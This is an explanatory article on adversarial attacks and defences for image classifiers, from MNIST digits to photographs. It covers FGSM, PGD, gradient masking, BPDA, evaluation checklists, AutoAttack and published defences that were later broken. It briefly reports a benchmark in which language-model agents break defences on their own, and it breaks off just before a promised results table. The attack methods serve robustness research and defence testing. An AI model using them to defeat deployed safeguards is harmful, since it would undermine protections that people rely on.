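# Adversarial defences on digit images and their accuracy cost on real photographs

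## Digit images, photographs, attacks and defences

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An adversarial defence is meant to counter such pictures by training the network differently, filtering its input, or detecting altered pictures. Researchers often try a new defence first on small images of handwritten digits. A defence that works there may fail on photographs, or may work only by making the classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures.

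In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network that classified 98.63% of its test digits correctly. It correctly labelled one of them, a 7, with a confidence of 0.9986. The researchers then changed the image's pixels, each by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network labelled it a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069. A person would still read it as a 7, because people can easily read digits after changes of up to 0.25, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. This attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label would count as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance.

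How easily someone finds such a change depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit images and look at the answers. But adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so a black-box attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. Resistance to white-box attackers implies resistance to black-box ones, but the reverse is not true. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that authors have used the two labels loosely, so a list of what the attacker knows is a safer guide than the label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly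 how the defence works.

### The image sets

Four public sets of labelled images come up again and again in this work.

| Set | Contents | Image size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scanned handwritten digits | 28 by 28, grey | 10 |
| SVHN | Photographed house numbers | 32 by 32, colour | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 by 32, colour | 10 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds of object | Larger, colour | 1,000 |

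MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its digits come from forms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected in the early 1990s. According to *Cold Case* (2019), a history of the set, 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote one part of the original collection and 500 high-school students wrote the other, which was much harder to classify. The makers of MNIST mixed the two, then scaled and centred every digit.

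SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is also a digit task, but on photographs. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) lists 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits, all from Google Street View. *Learning to see across Domains and Modalities* (2019) notes that many of the crops contain extra digits beside the labelled one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck.

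Undefended networks do very well on MNIST and less well as the pictures get harder. With ordinary training, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports similar figures, 99.50% and 95.29%. Newer and larger models do better on CIFAR-10, where Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found a median of 98.9% and a best result of 99.5% on published leaderboards. For ImageNet the median was 82.6% and the best 91.0%, so the median model misclassifies more than one clean image in six. SVHN is clearly harder to learn than MNIST. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) reports that the error of a network trained on SVHN stayed high for the first 150 passes through the data.

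Strictly, "synthetic digits" means digits that a computer has drawn. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* used 500,000 of them, made from Windows fonts with varying positions, colours and amounts of blur, to train a classifier for SVHN. *Typography-MNIST (TMNIST)* (2022) offers 29,900 digits in MNIST's format, drawn from 2,990 font styles. Some people use the phrase loosely for any clean set of digits, even MNIST, which consists of scanned handwritten digits.

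Researchers start with digits mostly because it is quick. The network of Hummel and colleagues needed two passes through the training images to reach 98.63% accuracy, and a model of that size trains in minutes. The images need little preparation, and anyone can see at a glance whether an altered 7 is still a 7. But the task is no longer much of a challenge. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that researchers widely consider MNIST "too easy" for present-day work.

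### Norms and the attack budget

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace it with a picture of something else, so every test needs a limit, and a limit needs a unit. Write x for the original image, as a list of pixel values from 0 to 1, and x' for the altered one. The difference δ = x' − x is the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual ways of measuring it:

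- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ: square every change, add the squares up and take the square root.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount. In a colour image a pixel counts once, even if all three of its colour values differ.

The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank two changes to an image in opposite orders. If an attacker turns one black pixel of an MNIST digit white, the perturbation measures 1 in all three norms. If the attacker instead shifts each of the 784 pixels by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is only 0.1, but the ℓ2 norm is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and the ℓ0 norm is 784.

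The attack budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A value of ε cannot be interpreted without its norm and pixel scale. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8 on that scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are far larger for MNIST than for photographs.

Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human eyesight very well, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within them. Carlini and colleagues still defend their use because a model that fails against small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though withstanding small perturbations does not guarantee safety from those attacks.

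### Two gradient attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower its loss, L, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label. To do this, the training program calculates how L depends on the weights. A gradient attack instead calculates how L depends on the image, then changes the image to raise L while leaving the weights fixed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

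x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

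Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works using a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, then moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the shift is 78.4m, whereas turning one pixel of average weight from black to white shifts the sum by only m. Each pixel changes only slightly, but all the changes move the sum in the same direction. They hypothesised that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

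Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))]

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it moves any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and can repeat the run from other random points. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it usually lowers accuracy more than FGSM does. At ε = 0.15, the network of Hummel and colleagues classified 60.20% of the test digits correctly under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD with 20 steps. Each percentage is an attacked accuracy, measured for one attack at one budget.

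### Families of defence

**Adversarial training** uses the attack as a teaching aid. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean digits and to FGSM versions of them, generated afresh as the network changed. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea into a general form, the min-max objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

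The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, S for the set of perturbations within the budget, and E for the average over images. The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation with the highest loss, and the trainer's outer problem is to find weights that keep that loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a realistic network, so Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of training images and updated the weights on the results. When they used FGSM with a large budget instead, the network overfitted to that narrow kind of perturbation and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class.

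**Input preprocessing and purification** methods leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image first to try to remove the perturbation. They use either a fixed operation, such as JPEG compression, or a second network trained to remove noise; *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) cites both sorts. On MNIST even binarisation works well, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) observes. Hummel and colleagues used milder rounding, to 16 grey levels per pixel, which raised accuracy on their PGD images from 32.47% to 46.56%. However, they made those images against the undefended network. An attacker who knew about the rounding could have allowed for it, so 46.56% probably overstates the protection.

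**Detection** flags suspicious images before or alongside the classifier, so that the system can refuse to answer. Its typical drawback is that it also flags some clean images. A detector that rejects every image stops every attack but is useless, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how many clean images are rejected at each threshold.

**Certified training** aims to produce a network whose robustness can be proved. Adversarial training estimates the inner maximum with an attack, which may miss the worst perturbation. The usual certified method instead calculates an upper bound on the loss within the budget and trains the network to lower that bound. If the bound for an image is low enough, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. The early successes were on MNIST with small perturbations. Carlini and colleagues wrote that by 2019 the best methods could certify a little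 robustness even on ImageNet, but that the best uncertified defences often appeared far more robust when their robustness was estimated. Most networks are also hard to certify after training, so the designer has to plan for the proof from the start.

### Attacked, robust and certified accuracy

Researchers want to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of test images that no perturbation within the budget can make it misclassify. In principle, they could measure this by trying every perturbation. But even if the attacker can shift each pixel of an MNIST digit by at most one of its 256 grey levels, there can be as many as 3⁷⁸⁴ versions of that image to check, a number with 375 digits.

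An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed changes to an image. If the model misclassifies any of the results, the image is not robust. Otherwise, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a change that causes an error. Attacked accuracy counts the image as correct in both of these last two cases, so it can only equal or exceed robust accuracy. The gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

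A proof errs in the opposite direction. If it goes through, the image is robust. If it does not, the image may still be robust, since the calculated ceiling on the loss is often higher than any loss an attacker could really reach. Certified accuracy counts only the images with a completed proof, and so can only equal or fall short of robust accuracy. Clean accuracy sits at the top, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget:

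certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

A hypothetical model classifies 97 of 100 clean digits correctly. The best available attack fools it on 30 of those, and a proof shows that no allowed attack can fool it on another 50. Its robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 50% and 67%, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow the range.

Many papers loosely label attacked accuracy "robust accuracy", and Bunzel likewise defines the term as accuracy under a standardised attack such as AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. Such a figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy unless a proof comes with it. Even a proof covers only the images it was carried out on, so certified accuracy is still an estimate for new images.

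## Running an attack that is strong enough

A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, so an evaluator has to check whether the attack could have been stronger. It may have been run with too little effort within its budget, for example with too few steps. It may also be the wrong attack for the defence, in which case extra effort won't help. The MNIST study by Hummel and colleagues is small enough to check for both faults by hand.

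### One evaluation, checked by arithmetic

The network has two convolutional layers, which respond to small local patterns, then a pooling layer, a hidden layer of 128 units and one output for each digit. Hummel and colleagues trained it on clean images only. They then attacked the test images with FGSM and PGD at seven ℓ∞ budgets, including zero. Each PGD run started from a random point within the budget and took 20 steps of 0.01. The last column of the table gives the width of the range in which the attacker may move a pixel, from ε below its original value to ε above it.

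| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Allowed range, 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63 | 98.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

At ε = 0.02, PGD and FGSM differ by only nine misclassified images in 10,000, probably because the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. At ε = 0.15, PGD makes the model misclassify 2,773 more images than FGSM does. The results also pass two basic checks, since accuracy falls with every increase in ε and PGD never does worse than FGSM.

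The PGD attack's settings look less adequate, because twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2. A pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range may need to reach the other end, a distance of 2ε. At ε = 0.10 that distance is exactly 0.2, which the attack can just cover. At ε = 0.15, a pixel that starts 0.15 below its original value can get no higher than 0.05 above it. At ε = 0.30, only a third of starting points lie within 0.2 of the far end. The PGD figures above ε = 0.10 may therefore be too high.

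The shortfall is smaller than it sounds, because most MNIST pixels are exactly black or white. A black pixel cannot go below 0, so its range is 0 to ε, and 20 steps can cross that at any budget up to 0.20. But the calculation assumes that every step goes in the same direction. Whenever the gradient changes sign, the pixel moves back, and an attack with 20 short steps has few left to make up the distance. This matters little at ε = 0.30, where only 41 images survive anyway. At ε = 0.15, a longer attack could well lower the 32.47% figure.

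Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, avoided the problem by tying the step size to the budget. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, the attack took 20 steps of ε/4 each. These add up to 5ε, enough to cross the allowed range two and a half times at any budget. The loss also levelled off before the last step, which is direct evidence that 20 steps of that size were enough.

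Hummel and colleagues repeated their attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts, and accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%. The average is therefore stable, but the images classified correctly may differ from run to run. The share classified correctly in all five runs would be a better estimate of robust accuracy, and it cannot exceed the lowest of the five figures, 32.36%.

### Rounding, and an attack that allows for it

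Hummel and colleagues raised accuracy at ε = 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56% by rounding to 16 levels, which is a form of bit-depth reduction. Binarisation at 0.5 is the same operation with two levels. The gain stayed between 14.08 and 14.60 points across the five random starts, so chance does not explain it. They offered the result as an illustration and warned against reading it as robustness.

The rounding may have raised accuracy mostly by shrinking the perturbation slightly. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they lie 1/15, or about 0.067, apart. A black pixel that PGD has raised to 0.15 then rounds to 0.133, and a white pixel lowered to 0.85 rounds to 0.867, so both changes shrink from 0.15 to 0.133. Linear interpolation between the PGD results at ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15 gives an accuracy of 46.7% at ε = 0.133, very close to the measured 46.56%. The match is probably partly luck,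 since PGD does not push every pixel to its limit. At ε = 0.17, rounding would have enlarged such changes instead, since a black pixel raised to 0.17 rounds up to 0.2.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. Here the attacker would treat the rounding and the network as a single classifier and look for images it misclassifies. For instance, the attacker can raise a grey pixel from 0.42, which rounds to 0.4, to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, so that the rounding enlarges the change.

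Ordinary PGD cannot attack through the rounding, because a rounded value changes only in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, when a pixel moves from 0.32 to 0.33, its rounded value stays at 0.333 and the network's output does not change. PGD would therefore never leave its starting point, and a careless evaluator might report almost no loss of accuracy and conclude that the defence was excellent.

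*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a way round this, the straight-through gradient. At each step, the attacker rounds the current image and runs the network on the result. The attacker then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image, and applies it to the unrounded image as if the rounding had not taken place. With g for the rounding and L for the loss, the approximation is:

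∇L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The left side is the gradient with respect to x, and the right side is the gradient with respect to z. The approximation treats the slope of g as 1, which is reasonable because g(x) is always close to x. Small steps add up in the unrounded image until a pixel crosses into the next level. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

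The general form of this method is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker can replace any troublesome operation with a smooth approximation. The attacker uses the approximation only to calculate the gradient and keeps the real defence when calculating the output. Using the approximation for both worked much less well against one of the defences in the paper and failed completely against another.

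*Obfuscated Gradients* used straight-through gradients to defeat bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression on ImageNet. An earlier paper had tested these two defences along with three other input transformations. The strongest of the five kept more than 60% accuracy under that paper's own attacks, but new attacks with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Hummel and colleagues did not attack through the rounding, so their 46.56% is only an upper bound on the defended classifier's robust accuracy. The true figure may be no better than the robust accuracy of the network alone.

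### Gradient masking

Rounding is designed to make gradients useless to the attacker, and training can have the same effect unintentionally. In both cases, known as gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient.

Adversarial training with FGSM is the best-studied example. The network's weights determine both how it classifies the attacked images and, through the gradient, which attacked images FGSM produces. The training loss can therefore fall in two ways. The network may learn to classify every image within the budget correctly, as intended. Or its loss may become so sharply curved around each training image that the gradient there points in a harmless direction, in which case FGSM produces weak perturbations and the training loss is equally low.

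*Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested for this with a small change to FGSM. The attacker first takes a random step of size α, to get away from the curved region, and only then calculates the gradient:

x' = x + α·sign(random noise)

x'' = x' + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x'))

The two steps together never exceed ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. The researchers applied it to five small networks they had trained on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.3. They also tried FGSM images they had made on other networks. The table gives error rates, so higher figures mean a more successful attack.

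| Network trained with FGSM | Error on FGSM images (%) | Error with a random step first (%) | Highest error on transferred images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers, dropout after them | 2.2 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Three convolutional layers, input dropout | 11.6 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Three convolutional layers, no input dropout | 4.3 | 40.6 | 17.9 |
| Two convolutional layers, pooling after each | 3.7 | 17.1 | 29.3 |
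| Fully connected layers only | 25.5 | 47.5 | 32.1 |

An evaluator who tried only FGSM on the third network would report an accuracy of 95.7% under attack. Adding the random step cuts that to 59.4% with the same perturbation budget and the same amount of computation. Before adversarial training, the random step had made the attack slightly weaker on a network of this design, which erred on 75.7% of FGSM images and 74.1% with the random step. Adversarial training also reduced the loss that FGSM produced, from 23% of the level that a strong iterative attack reached to only 1%.

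Transferred images, which the attacker made on another network without any access to the target, fooled the third network 17.9% of the time, while a white-box attacker, who could see all its weights, fooled it only 4.3% of the time. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attack must have gone wrong.

The second network is the exception. Input dropout, which randomly deletes some input pixels during training, seems to have varied the perturbations enough to prevent the masking.

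Training against the improved attack did not solve the problem. One MNIST network reached more than 90% accuracy on images made with the random step, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. The same pattern was more extreme on photographs. On an ImageNet network trained with a single-step attack, a random step followed by one gradient step produced a 64.8% error rate, while two gradient steps produced only 58.3%, so the first gradient step was less effective than a random one.

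### Checking the attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a long checklist from evaluations that had gone wrong. It makes sense to work through its most useful checks on an attack, along with the signs of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients*, starting with those that take the least effort.

1. Take more steps. Double the number until the accuracy stops falling, and plot accuracy against the number of steps. Try several step sizes as well, and make sure that the steps together can cross the full 2ε. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients* used between 100 and 10,000 steps. A defence that merely makes each attack slower has not become more robust, so there is no good reason to stop early to save time.

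2. Restart from several random points, and count an image as correct only if it survives every run. The same rule applies when combining different attacks. Suppose that a model classifies 100 clean images correctly, and that two attacks each fool 40 of them. If they fool different images, only 20 survive both, and the attacked accuracy is 20%. Reporting the better of the two attacks would give 60%.

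3. Try several losses. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers also use in training. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attacker can instead use the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest score for a wrong one, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner got past defensive distillation in this way. Targeted attacks on each of the wrong labels are also worth running, since an untargeted attack may head for the wrong one and get stuck.

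4. Run black-box attacks. One kind transfers adversarial examples from a substitute network, which should resemble the target as closely as possible. Another estimates the gradient from the changes in the target's output scores; SPSA is an example that has broken many defences. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label, but many more queries. Even random noise is useful as a test, with at least 10,000 tries per image. All of these should do worse than the white-box attack, and there should be very few individual images on which they succeed and it fails. If they do better, the gradients are probably masked.

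5. Use a very large budget. With ε = 0.5 under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. All the images are then identical, so a classifier can be right about only one of the ten digits, or roughly a tenth of MNIST. With ε = 1 the attacker can substitute any picture at all, and accuracy has to reach zero. If it does not, the attack is at fault, however good the defence may be. Hummel and colleagues' PGD attack had almost got there at ε = 0.30. Accuracy should also keep falling as the budget grows, and a long flat stretch in the curve is suspicious.

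6. Design an adaptive attack on the whole system. The evaluator has to ask why the earlier attacks failed and change them accordingly. If part of the defence has no useful gradient, BPDA supplies a substitute. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If there is a detector, the image has to fool the classifier and get past the detector at once. It is also worth attacking an undefended network with the same code, because an attack that fails there probably has a bug.

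The sixth check matters most and is the hardest to reduce to fixed steps. Carlini and colleagues see very little use in tests against attackers who do not know about the defence. Designers who change the defence after seeing the results need a new adaptive attack, much as someone who has tuned a model on test images needs new test images. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their list. They compiled it in 2019 and expected the common mistakes to change.

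### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to spare evaluators much of this tuning. The user chooses the norm and the budget, and the package runs four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss compares the score for the correct class with the highest score for a wrong one, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change this ratio, so an overconfident network does not flatten the gradient.
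- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. It needs the output scores but no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks in the package. The package covers the choice of step size, the use of more than one loss and one kind of black-box attack. Durgule notes that the measured robustness of many earlier models dropped considerably under these attacks.

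AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it is testing. Against rounding, for example, three of its attacks receive gradients of zero, and only Square Attack can make progress, within a limited number of queries. Random defences make single gradients unreliable and, according to Carlini and colleagues, were the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail. AutoAttack has a separate mode that averages gradients over random draws, but the user has to know to select it. If accuracy stays at 90% under AutoAttack, the evaluator still needs to run an adaptive attack.

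### The record of broken defences

The need for such checks is clear from how often published defences have failed. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted for 2018. All came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on useless gradients of one sort or another. New attacks defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers had set for the attacker. Here is how some of the accuracy figures changed:

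| Defence | Image set | Accuracy in the original paper (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so its gradient breaks down as it does with rounding. Its designers trained the network against an attack of their own and tested it with the same attack, which left accuracy at 80%. A stronger attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. In the original paper, a black-box attack using images transferred from another network had already reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did, which was a warning that the white-box attack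 was too weak.

PixelDefend uses a second network to redraw the image before classification. The redrawing involves so many successive operations that the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the complete system as impractical, but BPDA made one possible. For random resizing, the designers had attacked a small set of fixed resizing patterns and called attacking a larger set computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over random patterns reduced the accuracy to zero.

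The one partial success was against Defense-GAN, the only defence of the nine that the researchers tested on MNIST. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the most similar digit that a generative network can draw. Adversarial examples exist even among the generator's digits, but the attack fooled the complete system only 45% of the time. The new attacks did not reduce the published figures for the two defences without masked gradients, which were adversarial training with PGD and a closely related method.

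Researchers broke ten detection methods in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen defences in 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown ineffective. They consider gradient masking and related problems the most common reason for false claims.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can break defences on their own. In March 2025, the best agent cut accuracy to less than half its clean value on 11 of 51 real implementations. Another model did so on 18 of 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as tidy exercises. Newer models may well do better on both.

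### A recent claim about digits

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, report 98.37% accuracy with their defence under PGD on MNIST at a test budget of 0.2. Without the defence, the same classifier scored 99.10% on clean images and 9.67% under PGD. If 98.37% were close to the true robust accuracy, the defence would have recovered almost all the accuracy lost to attacks at that budget.

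The main part of the defence is a denoiser, a second network that cleans each image before classification. Pramanick and colleagues noticed that attacks mostly disturb fine detail, so they use a wavelet transform to split the image into coarse and fine components. A transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to combine, then rebuilds a clean image from these components and the original pixels. Finally, they retrain the classifier on denoised versions of attacked images. This retraining is important because the denoiser alone gives only 89.83% accuracy under PGD.

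Pramanick and colleagues do not state whether they attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. They describe the denoiser as a step that restores attacked images before the classifier receives them, which suggests that they made those images in advance against the classifier alone. If so, the test has the same flaw as the rounding test of Hummel and colleagues. It shows only that the denoiser can remove perturbations designed for a classifier that had no denoiser.

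Pramanick and colleagues also don't give the number of steps, step size or number of restarts for their attacks. They report only one test budget for each image set, so there is no curve showing that accuracy reaches zero as the budget grows. The four attacks they used are closely related. BIM is essentially PGD without the random start, and MI-FGSM is an iterative FGSM that blends each gradient with the previous ones. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues advise against counting near-identical attacks as separate evidence, and give BIM and PGD as their example. *Trans-defense* includes no black-box or adaptive attacks.

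Some of the comparison figures suggest that the attacks were weak. An adversarially trained network kept 88.24% accuracy under FGSM, but 90.05% under BIM and 91.81% under MI-FGSM. BIM and MI-FGSM take many steps, so they should not do worse than FGSM, which takes one. Defensive distillation kept 75.29% under PGD, although Carlini and Wagner had already defeated it. They did not limit their attacks to a budget of 0.2, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, a high score for a defence that has been defeated before is a reason to check the attack before trusting the other scores.

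An adaptive test would be fairly easy to run. The denoiser is a neural network, and the wavelet transform only adds and subtracts weighted pixel values, so gradients can pass through both without approximation. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that passing gradients through a smooth preprocessing step is often enough to defeat it. Pramanick and colleagues have published their code, so another researcher could run PGD through the complete system with several hundred steps and a few restarts, and raise the budget until the accuracy reaches zero. Without such a test, 98.37% is only an upper bound on the robust accuracy, which could be far lower.

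## Choosing the attack budget

Whether a network appears robust to a strong attack may depend on the attack budget. The undefended network of Hummel and colleagues would have looked robust to anyone who tested it only at ε = 0.02. The budget can also change which of two defences performs better.

### The customary budgets on one scale

Most ℓ∞ tests on MNIST use ε = 0.3. For photographs, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard budgets as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table puts all three budgets on the same scale and gives the largest ℓ2 perturbation each permits. This is ε√n, because the attacker can change all n pixel values by the full ε. Colour images have three values per pixel, and the ImageNet row assumes the common input size of 224 by 224.

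| Image set | ε, scale 0 to 1 | ε, scale 0 to 255 | Pixel values, n | Longest ℓ2 perturbation, ε√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.300 | 76.5 | 784 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 8 | 3,072 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.016 | 4 | 150,528 | 6.1 |

The MNIST budget is 9.6 times the CIFAR-10 budget and 19.1 times the ImageNet budget. In ℓ2 terms, the ImageNet budget is much closer to the MNIST budget, but only because ImageNet images have many more values to change. A digit drawn with 100 white pixels on a black background has an ℓ2 length of 10, so a perturbation of 8.4 is nearly as long as the digit.

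These conversions give the largest ℓ2 norm a perturbation can have within an ℓ∞ budget. They do not turn an ℓ∞ result into an ℓ2 result, because each budget allows some images that the other excludes. Scionis and colleagues list 0.5 as the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the 1.7 in the table. Yet an ℓ2 attacker may change a single colour value by the whole 0.5, which is 16 times the change the ℓ∞ budget allows.

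Not everyone keeps to the customary values. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) set the ImageNet budget at 16/255, four times the reference value, for some of their tests.

It is not clear who first chose 0.3 for digits, or why. Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that digits stay easy to read after changes of up to 0.25. By 2017, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and Mądry and colleagues had both used 0.3. Later researchers mostly kept it, probably to compare their results with those of Mądry and colleagues. So 0.3 is a useful convention, but not an estimate of what any real attacker can do.

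### Six classifiers under three norms

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, attacked six classifiers under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms. Four of them were fairly familiar:

- an ordinary convolutional network with no defence;
- a network of the same design that binarises every image at 0.5, in training and in testing;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image;
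- the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD at ε = 0.3.

The other two were versions of a new classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS). An ordinary network turns an image into ten scores in one pass. ABS contains ten small generative networks, one per digit, and each has learned to draw its own digit from a code of eight numbers. To classify an image, the program searches for the code with which each network reproduces the image best, then compares the ten reproductions. Apart from a constant, the score for digit c is:

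s(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − D(z) ]

Here z is the code, G_c(z) is the image that network c generates from it, σ is a fixed number, and D(z) is a penalty for unusual codes. The search tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Another network could estimate the code much faster, but an attacker could fool that network, so Schott and colleagues used one only during training. Binary ABS is the same classifier with binarised test images and a small correction to the scores.

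This design lets us calculate how large a perturbation the classifier must withstand. Let r be the ℓ2 distance from the image to the best reproduction of the correct digit, and d the distance to the nearest image that the network for any other digit can generate. A perturbation of length ε can raise r to at most r + ε and lower d to no less than d − ε. If we ignore the penalties, the classification cannot change while r + ε < d − ε, or ε < (d − r)/2. With the penalties included, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. The calculation assumes that the search finds the nearest image, so it is not quite a proof.

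The search also prevents an attacker from calculating gradients in the normal way. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, so they estimated gradients numerically, tried adversarial images made for other networks, and ran attacks that use only the predicted label. One of these, the Pointwise Attack, adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can. They also designed an attack for ABS that blends the image step by step with the best reproduction of a wrong digit. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation from any attack.

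The table gives attacked accuracy at three budgets. The last column is the median ℓ∞ distance, the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%.

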